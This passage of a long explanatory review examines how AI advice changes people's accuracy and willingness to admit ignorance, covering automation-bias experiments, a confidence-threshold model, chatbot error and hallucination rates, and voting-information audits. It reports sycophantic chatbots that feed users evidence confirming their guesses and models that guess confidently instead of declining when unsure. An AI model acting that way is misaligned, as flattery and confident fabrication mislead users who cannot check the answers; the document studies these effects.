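The decline may have varied among participants. According to MIT News, the researchers classified a fifth of them as "Dependency Developers", who gradually went from judging for themselves to accepting what the AI told them.

### Doctors and deliberately wrong advice

Doctors are a useful comparison because they have the expert knowledge to judge the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether training protects them from automation bias, the tendency to follow automated aids even against other evidence. NEJM Clinician, which summarizes medical research for doctors, reports that 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or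 suggestions with serious errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and the group with flawed suggestions did significantly worse. The course therefore didn't make them immune to automation bias. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

An earlier experiment measured how much experience helps. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

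| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice best, but even their accuracy was 37 points lower with wrong advice than with right advice. These drops include any gain from right advice, so they are not directly comparable with the drop in the film study, which was measured against no advice. In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, accuracy was almost 40 points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, but only 14 points lower than when people worked alone.

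A larger simulated study of 223 health professionals did have a baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below that baseline, while right advice raised the probability of a correct decision tenfold. That figure probably refers to odds, because a probability can increase tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less. The review also reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check, which may help explain why there was so much copying in the film study.

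Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed up to six written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so doctors who copied its answers could have done much better than either group. But each doctor had to decide what to ask the chatbot, and some may never have seen its best diagnosis.

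### Too much trust and too little

| Experiment | Task | How often the AI was right | Could people decline to answer? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film study, Study 4, unpaid | Film details | Almost never | Yes | Accuracy was 7% with AI and 27% without |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | Reasoning puzzles | About half the time | Not measured | Right advice added 25 points; wrong advice cost 14 |
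| Zonca and colleagues, first experiment | Direction of moving dots | 45% on average | No | Accuracy rose 9 points, less than it could have |
| Rani and colleagues | Real or fake news | Always | No | Accuracy rose 21 points with AI; later unaided accuracy fell |
| Radiologists | Mammograms | 76% | Not reported | Wrong suggestions sharply lowered accuracy |
| AI-trained physicians | Invented medical cases | Depended on the group | Not reported | Flawed suggestions lowered performance |
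| Physicians in 2024 | Written medical cases | Scored about 90% alone | Not reported | Access to AI made little difference |

People who adjust too little to the quality of advice can rely too much on bad advice and too little on good advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combines 129 datasets with 17,296 people, from experiments in which people made an estimate, received advice and could revise it. They moved their estimates 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Moving a third of the way is too much if the adviser is bad, and moving half of the way is too little if the adviser is excellent. Shaw and Nave's participants also distinguished only weakly between good and bad advice. In Study 1, those who consulted the assistant followed 93% of its right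 answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

This doesn't explain why people trusted advice so much more overall in the film study than when judging dots. The most important difference is probably that many people in the film study had no answer of their own, while Zonca and colleagues' participants had just seen the dots and chosen a direction. Those participants were also too sure of their choices, with an average confidence of 69% and an accuracy of 46% in the first experiment.

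The form of the answer also affects how people use advice. Someone who thinks the dots moved north and is advised "east" can compromise by answering "northeast". When the choice is between a cat and a monkey, no compromise is possible, so a person who thinks the AI is slightly more likely to be right should copy its answer. A small difference in trust can therefore produce a large difference in behavior.

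People judging dots also saw the correct answer after every trial, so they had many chances to notice a poor adviser. In the film study nobody got feedback, and the radiologists' early experience was misleading because the first ten suggestions were all correct. No experiment varied all these conditions, so it isn't clear how much each one matters.

### How reliable an AI has to be

Whether access to an AI helps or harms accuracy depends on how often it is right. Let *A*₀ be people's accuracy without AI, *A*ᵣ their accuracy when it is right and *A*𝓌 their accuracy when it is wrong. If people use the advice in the same way however reliable the AI is, access raises accuracy when the AI is right more often than

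(*A*₀ − *A*𝓌) / (*A*ᵣ − *A*𝓌).

In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, this threshold was (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5), or about 36%. The AI could therefore be less accurate than its users and still help, because they consulted it on only some puzzles and rejected some of its errors. For the Study 3 group that received payment and feedback, the threshold was about 53%, mainly because these people solved more puzzles on their own.

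With a better model, accuracy in the film study would almost certainly have risen a lot instead of falling. ChatGPT-5.5 answered five of the six questions correctly, and unpaid participants in Study 4 seem to have followed the advice for about nine in ten answers. If they had followed ChatGPT-5.5 as often and otherwise done as well as the baseline group, they would have got about 78% of the questions right, compared with 27% for people without AI. They would also have given fewer wrong answers, about 19% instead of 38%.

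When wrong answers are costly, an AI has to be more reliable to be worth following, because people could often say "I don't know" instead of answering wrongly. In Study 3 of the film experiments, the paid baseline group got 27% right and 32% wrong and withheld the rest. Someone who copied every answer from an AI that was right 40% of the time would have been much more accurate than that group, but would have lost an average of 12 cents instead of 3. The AI would have had to be right about 47% of the time for copying it to beat the baseline group's earnings. An experiment that makes everyone answer can't measure this loss, because it doesn't show how many of the wrong answers people would have withheld.

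## Why an available answer might end doubt

Two people who are equally unsure about the turtle in *Momo* may respond differently, one typing "green" and the other "I don't know". Psychologists explain this by separating how sure a person is from how sure they need to be before they answer. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) turned this idea into a model in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*. Marcoccia and colleagues draw on that model when they suggest that AI makes people more willing to answer.

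### The threshold model

In the model, a person looks for the best answer they can find, even if it is a wild guess, and judges the chance that it is right. They give the answer if that chance reaches their answering threshold, and otherwise withhold it. The threshold depends on the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one.

Suppose that a right answer gains *g*, a wrong one loses *l*, and a withheld one earns nothing. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l* on average. This is more than zero when

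*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

In the film study, *g* and *l* were both ten cents, which gives 10/20, the 50% threshold described earlier. If a wrong answer had cost a dollar, the threshold would have been 100/110, or 91%. When participants aren't paid, the threshold depends on things like the satisfaction of being right and the embarrassment of being wrong.

Koriat and Goldsmith tested the model on 71 students at the University of Haifa, using 60 general-knowledge questions. The students first had to answer every question and rate the chance that each answer was right. They then took the same test again with money at stake and permission to skip questions. By comparing the two rounds, the researchers estimated one confidence threshold for each student that best separated the answers the student gave from those they withheld. These thresholds correctly sorted 92% of the responses.

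| Payment for each answer | Ideal threshold | Average threshold, written answers | Average threshold, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 1 shekel or lose 1 | 50% | 50% | 71% |
| Gain 1 shekel or lose 10 | 91% | 80% | 88% |

Being able to skip questions made the students' answers much more reliable. Those who came up with their own answers, as participants did in the film study, got 47% right when they had to answer every question. When they could skip questions and stood to gain or lose one shekel, 76% of the answers they gave were right.

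A second experiment, with 30 students, showed how this can go wrong. Some of its questions tend to bring a wrong answer to mind, such as the capital of Australia, which many people think is Sydney. On these questions, students were right 12% of the time but 32% confident on average. On ordinary questions, they were right 28% of the time and 31% confident. They were about equally strict about when to answer both kinds, with thresholds of 63% and 68%. They made more mistakes on the misleading questions because their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. An AI reply that Asenath has a monkey could mislead people in the same way, by giving them a convincing wrong answer.

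Goldsmith and Koriat (2008) later pointed out that people also control how precise their answers are. Someone who isn't sure what Monica drives can type "a car", which is more likely to be right than any particular model. A participant who copies "a 2007 Fiat 500" gives up this kind of caution too, and the film study's main outcome doesn't measure that loss.

### A lower threshold or higher confidence

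Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people require less confidence to respond when a fluent answer is available, which would mean a lower threshold. But people would also withhold fewer answers if the AI's reply made them more confident, and the rate of withheld answers alone can't distinguish these explanations. For example, a paid participant who is 20% sure that the turtle is green and has a threshold of 50% would write "I don't know" when working alone. After seeing the AI's reply, they would answer if they became 76% sure of an answer and kept the same threshold, or if they stayed 20% sure but lowered their threshold to 15%.

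The confidence ratings in Study 2 favor the explanation that confidence rose. In the unpaid groups they went from 30 to 76, enough to eliminate most "I don't know" answers even if the threshold stayed the same. In the model, a lower threshold would reduce average confidence in the answers people gave, because they would give answers they were less sure of. The paper suggests instead that a lower threshold would also inflate confidence.

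The threshold could also have fallen. Judging from the paper's standard errors, participants' average ratings in the AI groups had a standard deviation of about 23 points. If those averages roughly followed a bell curve, about 15% of the paid AI group averaged below 50, yet the group withheld fewer than 2% of its answers. So some people answered when, by their own ratings, they should have expected to lose money. But the paid baseline group did this too, so the threshold people used in Study 2 was probably below 50% even without AI.

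To find out whether AI lowers the threshold for answering, researchers would need to compare how often people with and without AI withhold answers when they are equally confident. Suppose people without AI withhold half of the answers they think have a 30% chance of being right. If people with AI withhold only a tenth of such answers, their threshold is lower.

Study 2 can't provide this comparison, although it collected a rating after every question. Participants who typed "I don't know" rated that response, and the study didn't record the guess they had decided against. Koriat and Goldsmith avoided the problem by collecting everyone's best guess and confidence separately from the decision to answer. A new experiment would also need a harsher payment rule, because people with AI withheld too few answers to compare. If a correct answer earned ten cents and a wrong one lost a dollar, someone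 who was 76% sure would lose 16 cents on average by answering. If AI raises only confidence, many people should go back to "I don't know" under that rule.

### Fluent answers and "epistemia"

Confidence might rise partly because people treat fluent, assured language as a sign of truth. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) reviews evidence that people tend to believe statements that are easy to process, even when researchers have artificially made them easier. It also cites a mock trial in which jurors found confident witnesses more credible than hesitant ones.

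Two of the three also wrote the film study, and they use the term "epistemia" for cases where plausible language replaces checking whether a claim is true. The user then feels that they know the answer without having judged it. Someone who reads that the turtle is grey, and that people often call it "the Grey Turtle", has a complete answer with a supporting detail and no obvious reason to question it.

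Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that epistemia does not depend on how often the AI is wrong, because users of an accurate system also skip checking. The film study can't test this, since its AI was almost always wrong. The claim also makes epistemia hard to distinguish from sensible reliance on a good source. For example, few people would see a problem with someone looking up a train in the official timetable without checking it.

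*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) accepts the warning that fluent text can hide a lack of justification, but rejects the comparison between human and machine judgment behind that warning. Part of that comparison is that people can withhold judgment, while a language model must always answer. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that users may "inherit" this inability to withhold judgment. The claim that a model must always answer is too strong for current models, because GPT-5-mini often declined to answer in the tests that Kalai and colleagues discuss. The claim does fit the 18 recorded replies, which all gave an answer.

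It isn't clear how much the fluency of an explanation matters. According to PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, researchers suggested that a fluent, instant explanation from an AI can create an illusion of understanding. But in the 2026 logic experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, reading the AI's reasoning did not raise people's estimates of their scores, which suggests that an answer without an explanation, such as "grey", may be enough to end someone's doubt.

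### Mistaking the AI's knowledge for one's own

People may also mistake a partner's knowledge for their own. *Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) found this effect with the internet in nine experiments. People who searched online for explanations came to overrate their own understanding, even when the search found nothing. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated the effect. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain things higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. *Overconfidence without Understanding* reports a similar illusion among 102 university students, some of whom got explanations from a chatbot.

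If the act of searching matters, advice that people request should affect them more than advice that appears automatically. In the film study, withheld answers fell by about the same amount in both cases. This counts against searching as the main cause, though Study 4 didn't measure confidence.

Just having a source within reach may make people feel that they know more. *Too humble for words* describes research in which people rated their ability to answer factual questions without the internet more highly when they had access to it. But an experiment at the University of Waterloo in Canada found that access made people more willing to admit ignorance. About 100 people said whether they knew the answers to questions such as "What is the capital of France?", and half had to look up any answer they didn't know. That half were about 5% more likely to say they didn't know, Fortune (2015) reported.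 Risko, in *Access to the Internet influences our willingness to answer questions*, suggests that people may be less keen to offer an uncertain answer because finding the right one is rewarding.

The order of events may explain the difference from the film study. In the Canadian experiment, people had to admit they didn't know before they could see the answer. In the film study, people could read the AI's answer first, and anyone who then wrote "I don't know" was turning down an answer already on the screen.

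In the researcher Adrian Ward's experiments with Google, people who wrote down their own answers before searching were less confident in their cognitive abilities than people who searched straight away, according to PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*. A 25-second delay before the search results also reduced overconfidence, the New Statesman (2022) reported. Both changes gave people a chance to notice how little they knew without Google, which fits the idea that they otherwise confuse what they know with what they can find on Google.

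This explanation fits the film study less well. It predicts that people with AI will overrate their own memory for films, which the study didn't measure. In the event-planning experiments by Colombatto and colleagues, seeing AI advice had no overall effect on people's confidence in themselves.

### Automation bias and the cost of being wrong

Research on automation bias began with aids such as cockpit warning systems, which people check less as they come to trust them. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied less on automated aids when researchers held them accountable for accuracy, and liken their own payment rule to that accountability. The loss of right answers in the film study could be a form of automation bias. But most participants could check the AI only against a guess, which is weaker evidence than a pilot gets from a working instrument.

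Quattrociocchi and colleagues distinguish epistemia from automation bias. They argue that people can trust a system too much only if it could deserve trust, and that a language model can't because it has no beliefs. This argument is unconvincing because a thermometer has no beliefs either, yet people can trust it more or less than its accuracy warrants.

An AI answer may also make a mistake feel less bad, because the person can blame the AI. This would make *l* smaller in the threshold formula. Suppose an unpaid participant dislikes being wrong as much as they like being right, which puts their threshold at 50%. If a wrong answer feels only a quarter as bad when it comes from an AI, the threshold falls to 0.25/1.25, or 20%. This would actually lower the threshold, but it can't explain why confidence rose.

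The existing data can't settle how much each explanation contributes, and more than one could be right. Different experiments could test them:

| Explanation | What the AI changes | Possible experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent language | Confidence in the answer | Give the same wrong answer in polished and clumsy wording | People withhold more answers after the clumsy wording |
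| Shared knowledge | Confidence in one's own memory | Ask people to predict their score on new film questions without AI | People who have used AI predict higher scores |
| Automation bias | How carefully people check | Show a film still that contradicts the AI's reply | People copy the reply despite the picture |
| Lower cost of mistakes | The answering threshold | Tell some people that others will blame them for any mistakes | They withhold more answers at the same level of confidence |

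### Was it reasonable to trust the AI?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results cannot reflect "sensible delegation to a reliable tool", because the AI was usually wrong. But whether it is sensible to rely on a source depends on what a person can know about it. Someone who follows a good pharmacist's advice on the one day it is wrong has still acted sensibly.

Participants had little sign of how unreliable this AI was, so their best evidence was their past experience with chatbots. Relying on that experience would have worked well with a leading system, even on these questions. A paid participant who copied ChatGPT-5.5's six answers, five of them right, would have gained 40 cents, while one who wrote "I don't know" six times would have gained nothing. Average confidence of 76 would have been slightly too low. On this view, participants behaved sensibly, and the researchers gave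 them an unusually bad source without warning.

The results from paid participants are some evidence against this view. These participants had no extra information about the AI's accuracy, yet they asked for its advice less often and got more answers right. If everyone who copied the AI had done so after careful thought, a reward for accuracy should not have reduced copying.

This shows that some unpaid participants copied to save effort. However, saving effort is reasonable when nothing depends on the answer, and most of the reliance remained when participants were paid. Paid participants in Studies 2 and 3 still asked for advice on at least three-quarters of the questions. Payment may also have made them suspect that the advice contained mistakes, because every question came with a reminder that mistakes cost money.

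The authors also point out that people with AI lost answers they would otherwise have got right, so the advice did more than fill gaps in their knowledge. But giving up a right answer can be reasonable. In the earlier turtle example, the person who had never seen *Momo* had good reason to switch from "green" to "grey". Switching would be unreasonable only for someone with good reason to trust their own answer more than the AI's. There were probably few such people, since average confidence in the unpaid baseline group was 30. To find them, researchers would have to record each person's answer and confidence before showing the advice.

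A better criticism of the participants is that they should have trusted the AI less on obscure questions. Many chatbot users know that these systems make things up, and a chatbot is more likely to invent an answer about an Italian comedy than about the capital of France. A paid participant who thought the reply was more likely wrong than right, and who had no better answer, should have written "I don't know". The paid AI group in Study 2 did so for fewer than 2% of the questions. That suggests they trusted the AI too much, but only modestly, because even experienced users would struggle to tell which obscure questions a chatbot can answer. All three leading chatbots failed on the question about Monica's car, but two of them answered the turtle question correctly.

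### Why people usually discount advice

In older research, people relied on advice too little. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal, which found that people typically move only about a third of the way toward an adviser's opinion, even when averaging the two opinions would be more accurate. A common explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. In the film study, people may have seen more reasons for the AI's answer than for their own. Someone guessing the turtle's color has hardly any reasons for their answer, while an AI reply might mention the novel behind the film.

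The authors write that their participants "did the opposite" of discounting advice, but people can discount advice or do the opposite only if they already have an opinion, and someone who would have written "I don't know" has none. In Study 3, the unpaid baseline group answered 68% of the questions. On questions that people would have answered on their own, the loss of right answers suggests that they gave the AI far more than a third of the weight, although these questions left little room for compromise.

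### How a reasonable person can become overconfident

A person can update their beliefs correctly and still become too sure if they are wrong about where the evidence comes from. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show this mathematically for sycophantic chatbots, which tend to agree with their users. In their model, a person tells a chatbot what they believe, and the chatbot replies with examples that fit the belief. The person treats these examples as a fair sample of the world and updates by Bayes' rule.

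Suppose people think that two explanations, A and B, are equally likely, and each person mentions one of them at random. Evidence of a certain kind turns up 80% of the time if A is true and 20% of the time if B is true. When someone mentions A, the chatbot produces evidence as though A were true. Four times in five, the evidence raises the person's confidence in A from 50% to 80%, and one time in five it lowers it to 20%. The average is

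0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

People who mention B become surer of B by the same amount. Average belief in A is still 50%, so the group has learned nothing about which explanation is true, yet its members are surer than before. Batista and Griffiths prove that the group's average belief stays the same for any set of explanations. Averaged over the beliefs people mention, each piece of evidence turns up exactly as often as people using Bayes' rule would expect, so their updates cancel out. But if four of the chatbot's five replies to one person favor A, that person's confidence in A reaches 64/65, or 98%.

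The researchers tested the idea with 557 people, who tried to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4 and 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess and rated their confidence, and between rounds the chatbot gave them a new sequence. Someone who guessed "increases by two" might see 8, 10 and 12, which fits the guess without revealing that it is too narrow. This table covers four of the chatbot's five versions.

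| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list that fitted the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To support the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People using the ordinary chatbot became slightly surer of their guesses, though they found the rule only about a fifth as often as people given random sequences. The confidence results call for some caution because 16% of the random group gave no final rating, compared with 2% of the group whose chatbot supported their guesses. But the 62-point gap in confidence is too large for the missing ratings to explain.

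The AI in the film study never saw what participants thought, so it wasn't sycophantic. It could still mislead a reasonable person for a similar reason. People in the number task mistook selected examples for a fair sample, and people in the film study probably mistook a guess for a fact the model had learned. However, a sycophantic chatbot makes people surer of an answer they already have, while the film study's AI often replaced their answer or gave them one when they had none.

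## How often this situation arises in ordinary AI use

AI advice can do the harm that Marcoccia and colleagues found only if the AI's answer is wrong, the user can't tell, and the user doesn't check it. The chance of all three happening together is

P(wrong) × P(can't tell, if wrong) × P(doesn't check, if wrong and can't tell).

The film study used questions that its AI got wrong, so the first number was close to 1. The number is much lower in ordinary use, and researchers have measured it far better than the other two.

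### How often AI answers are wrong

The best models are now nearly always right on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that most people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. The tasks come in sets of four closely related versions, and the researchers also calculated how often a model would get all four versions right four times each. The same five models averaged 86% on this stricter measure.

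Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Step 3.5 Flash had no picture, so its errors on the film questions had a different cause.

Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one earlier model had failed, so these error rates don't apply to easy questions in general. The models also had no access to web search or other tools.

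A study of voting information comes closer to everyday use because it took its questions from those Google's search box suggests as people type. A nonprofit commissioned researchers to test seven AI products before the US midterm elections of November 2026. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). The nonprofit judged that 5.9% of the logistics answers could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Across all the election questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

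Error rates differed widely between products. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. According to McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on Claude's website.

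*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) audited Google's search summaries from March and April 2026, the kind of summary that Study 4 imitated. Google showed a summary for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions. The auditors checked 98,020 claims from the summaries against the web pages they cited and found no support for 11.0% of the claims. A claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't mention it, so this figure is not an error rate.

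These figures are all far lower than the film study's, where at least 16 of the 18 recorded replies were wrong. The worst result in the voting study was one wrong answer in three.

### Why models guess

A model does less harm by admitting that it doesn't know than by giving a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that models rarely admit not knowing, partly because most tests measure only accuracy, which favors guessing.

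Suppose a model takes a ten-question test. It knows six of the answers and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other four correctly. If it guesses, it gets seven right and three wrong on average, for an accuracy of 70%. If it declines those four questions, it makes no mistakes but scores only 60%. If each wrong answer lost a point, declining would score higher, with six points to four for guessing.

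Developers use test scores to decide which models and training methods to keep, so a method that makes a model more cautious can appear to make it worse. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

The researchers also tried a simple way to reduce guessing. A model answered each question twice, compared its two answers, and declined if they disagreed. The table shows GPT-5's results with this method on the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA. The shares of wrong and declined answers follow from the two scores they report, accuracy and accuracy minus errors.

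| GPT-5 on SimpleQA | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Declining when its two answers disagreed | 42% | 14% | 44% |

The comparison removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers, but accuracy fell by seven points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The other three models in the experiment also made fewer errors and lost accuracy.

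Anthropic's models show the same trade-off. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when answering from memory. It gives more right answers, so it would rank higher on accuracy alone, but it also gives more wrong ones, and its score after subtracting errors is slightly lower.

The argument about test scores is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Kalai and colleagues studied the tests' rules but not how those rules affected developers' decisions. Models may also guess because they can't identify which of their answers are doubtful. In one part of the experiment, the researchers told the models the scoring rule in advance. When a wrong answer lost as many points as three or nine right answers gained, all four models scored below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but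 not nearly enough. Comparing two answers worked, which suggests that models could often detect their own guesses with a little extra computation.

### How often current models decline

Some current models almost always decline when they don't know, while others hardly ever do. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong guesses, using the same scoring as the film study's payment rule. They also defined a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right:

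wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined).

The rate is 100% for a model that always guesses wrong when it doesn't know, and 0% for one that always declines to answer.

In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon share the lowest rate, 4%. When these models didn't have the right answer, they nearly always declined or gave a partly right one. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, so a low rate doesn't mean that a model knows much.

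Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest overall score because it got so many questions right, but it does much worse on this measure. It got 79% right and had a net score of 67, so it got about 12% wrong. That leaves about 9% that it declined or got partly right. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 12/21, or 57%, though rounding in the published figures means it could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

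Smaller models that anyone can download may be much worse. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 142 factual questions. On clearly worded questions, the models were right 60% of the time, wrong 38% of the time and declined to answer less than 2% of the time. They declined only about 4% of the questions they didn't get right. Everyday error rates may be lower, because the researchers turned off or minimized the models' step-by-step reasoning and took some of the questions from a test designed to provoke false answers.

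Sadi and colleagues also removed essential information from each question. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The best response is to ask which chief, but the models asked for clarification or declined to answer only 34% of the time. They answered the other questions, and 52% of those answers were wrong.

The language of the question can also matter. In the voting study, 32% of responses to Spanish questions were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Some of these may have been technical failures, so the products weren't necessarily more cautious in Spanish.

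### Whether users can tell

The wording of an answer is a poor guide to whether it is right. Sadi and colleagues found no expression of doubt in 75% of the wrong answers. Hedged answers were wrong more often than the others, at 64%, but a user who trusted every answer without a "might" or an "I think" would still have been misled 40% of the time.

When Anthropic's models failed one of the simple tasks in Kelly and colleagues' test, they expressed doubt or offered alternatives 39% of the time, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers didn't count how often the models hedged when they were right, so it isn't clear that the extra hedging would help anyone spot a mistake.

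Asking the same question again sometimes exposes a guess, but this seems to work less well with the best current models. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts at the simple tasks, and at least one of four attempts was right on 97.9% of the tasks. When it got a task wrong once, it almost always got it wrong every time. A user might still notice a problem if the wrong answers differed, but would get no such warning if the model miscounted the mugs in the same way each time.

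Whether a user can spot an error also depends on the task. Anyone who doubts a count of coffee mugs can check the picture, and people who tried Kelly and colleagues' tasks typically needed about a minute for each. Someone who asks for a registration deadline usually doesn't know it, and a date that is a week too late looks as plausible as the right one. Bot Mutiny reports an example from the voting study in which Claude gave deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

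Harjinder Gill, a psychologist at the University of Guelph, says in Canadian HR Reporter's *AI makes it harder for workers to admit ‘I don’t know’* (2026) that experienced employees can see where an AI is missing something, while a newcomer writing their first report may not. The mammogram experiment described earlier partly supports her view.

### Whether people check

Many people could be misled by chatbots. McQue cites a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users, or roughly one adult in five, said they searched for information with them.

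There is much less evidence on how often these people check what they read. *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* (Montti, 2026) describes a study that tracked more than 1,000 users and found that Google's AI search sent fewer clicks to other websites. This suggests that checking is uncommon, since people can't compare the AI's answer with cited pages they never open. But people also click for reasons other than checking, so fewer clicks may only mean that they found what they wanted sooner. They can also check without clicking, by asking a colleague or searching again later.

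Opening the cited page doesn't always settle the matter either. In the audit of Google's summaries, the linked pages contained nothing to support about one claim in nine. A careful reader who checked them would know to keep looking, but the film study's participants couldn't have learned that from what was on their screens.

At work, people may have social reasons to avoid saying "I don't know". The company Use.ai surveyed 10,417 working adults in North America, Europe, Australia and Latin America. According to Canadian HR Reporter, 56% said AI made it feel riskier to admit not knowing something. The figure was 71% among workers aged 18 to 29 and 44% among those aged 45 and older. Of all the workers surveyed, 49% said that managers and colleagues expected or assumed that workers had asked an AI before asking them a question.

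These answers measure feelings, and someone who feels that admitting ignorance is risky may still do it. The survey's closest measure of behavior was that 37% said they had pretended to know something at work in the past six months. People did this long before chatbots existed, so without an earlier figure for comparison, the 37% can't show that AI has made it more common.

The survey also suggests a different cause from the one in the film study. Use.ai's respondents worried about what colleagues would think. The film study's participants stopped saying "I don't know" even though they were strangers answering online, with no manager or colleague to impress. If both effects are real, they could combine at work, where employees have an answer on the screen and also want to avoid looking ignorant. But a mistake at work can cost far more than ten cents, which gives people a stronger reason to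 check.

### When an unreliable AI is still worth using

An AI that makes mistakes can still leave people better off if they would have made more mistakes without it. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it is important to consider what voters would do otherwise, since few will spend hours researching candidates at the county clerk's office. He said he would have recommended an ordinary internet search a year earlier, but that AI tools were becoming more accurate.

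NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) makes a similar comparison. The chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One expert said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine.

An invented example shows how the comparison works. Suppose 100 people need to know a registration deadline. On their own, 60 would get it right, 15 would get it wrong and 25 would say "I don't know". Now suppose that they all copy a chatbot that always answers and is wrong a fraction *e* of the time. A right answer is worth one point, a wrong one costs *L* points, and "I don't know" is worth nothing. The group's total is

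- without the chatbot: 60 − 15*L*
- with the chatbot: 100(1 − *e*) − 100*eL*

The two totals are equal when

*e* = (0.40 + 0.15*L*) / (1 + *L*).

If the penalty for a mistake is one point, the chatbot helps as long as it is wrong less than 27.5% of the time. If the penalty is nine points, perhaps because a mistake means losing the chance to vote, the limit falls to 17.5%. However large the penalty, the limit never drops below 15%, the share of people who would have been wrong without the chatbot.

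This table applies the example to the error rates from the voting study.

| Where people get the answer | Total if a mistake costs 1 point | Total if a mistake costs 9 points |
|---|---|---|
| Their own knowledge | 45 | −75 |
| Chatbot wrong 10% of the time (ChatGPT) | 80 | 0 |
| Chatbot wrong 14% of the time (the average) | 72 | −40 |
| Chatbot wrong 25% of the time (Copilot) | 50 | −150 |
| Chatbot wrong 33% of the time (Claude) | 34 | −230 |

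With these invented voters, a chatbot as accurate as ChatGPT helps whether mistakes have minor or serious consequences, and one as inaccurate as Claude does harm in both cases. One like Copilot helps slightly when the consequences are minor and does harm when they are serious. Voters who knew less to begin with would gain more from all of them. That matters because people probably ask chatbots mostly about things they don't know, although chatbots may also make the most mistakes on those questions.

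Outside the laboratory, someone who realizes that they don't know a deadline may look it up on an official website, a benefit people lose when they stop saying "I don't know". If that benefit makes "I don't know" worth 0.8 points instead of zero, the highest error rate at which the chatbot still helps falls from 27.5% to 17.5% when the penalty for a mistake is one point, and from 17.5% to 15.5% when it is nine.

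## What might bring doubt back

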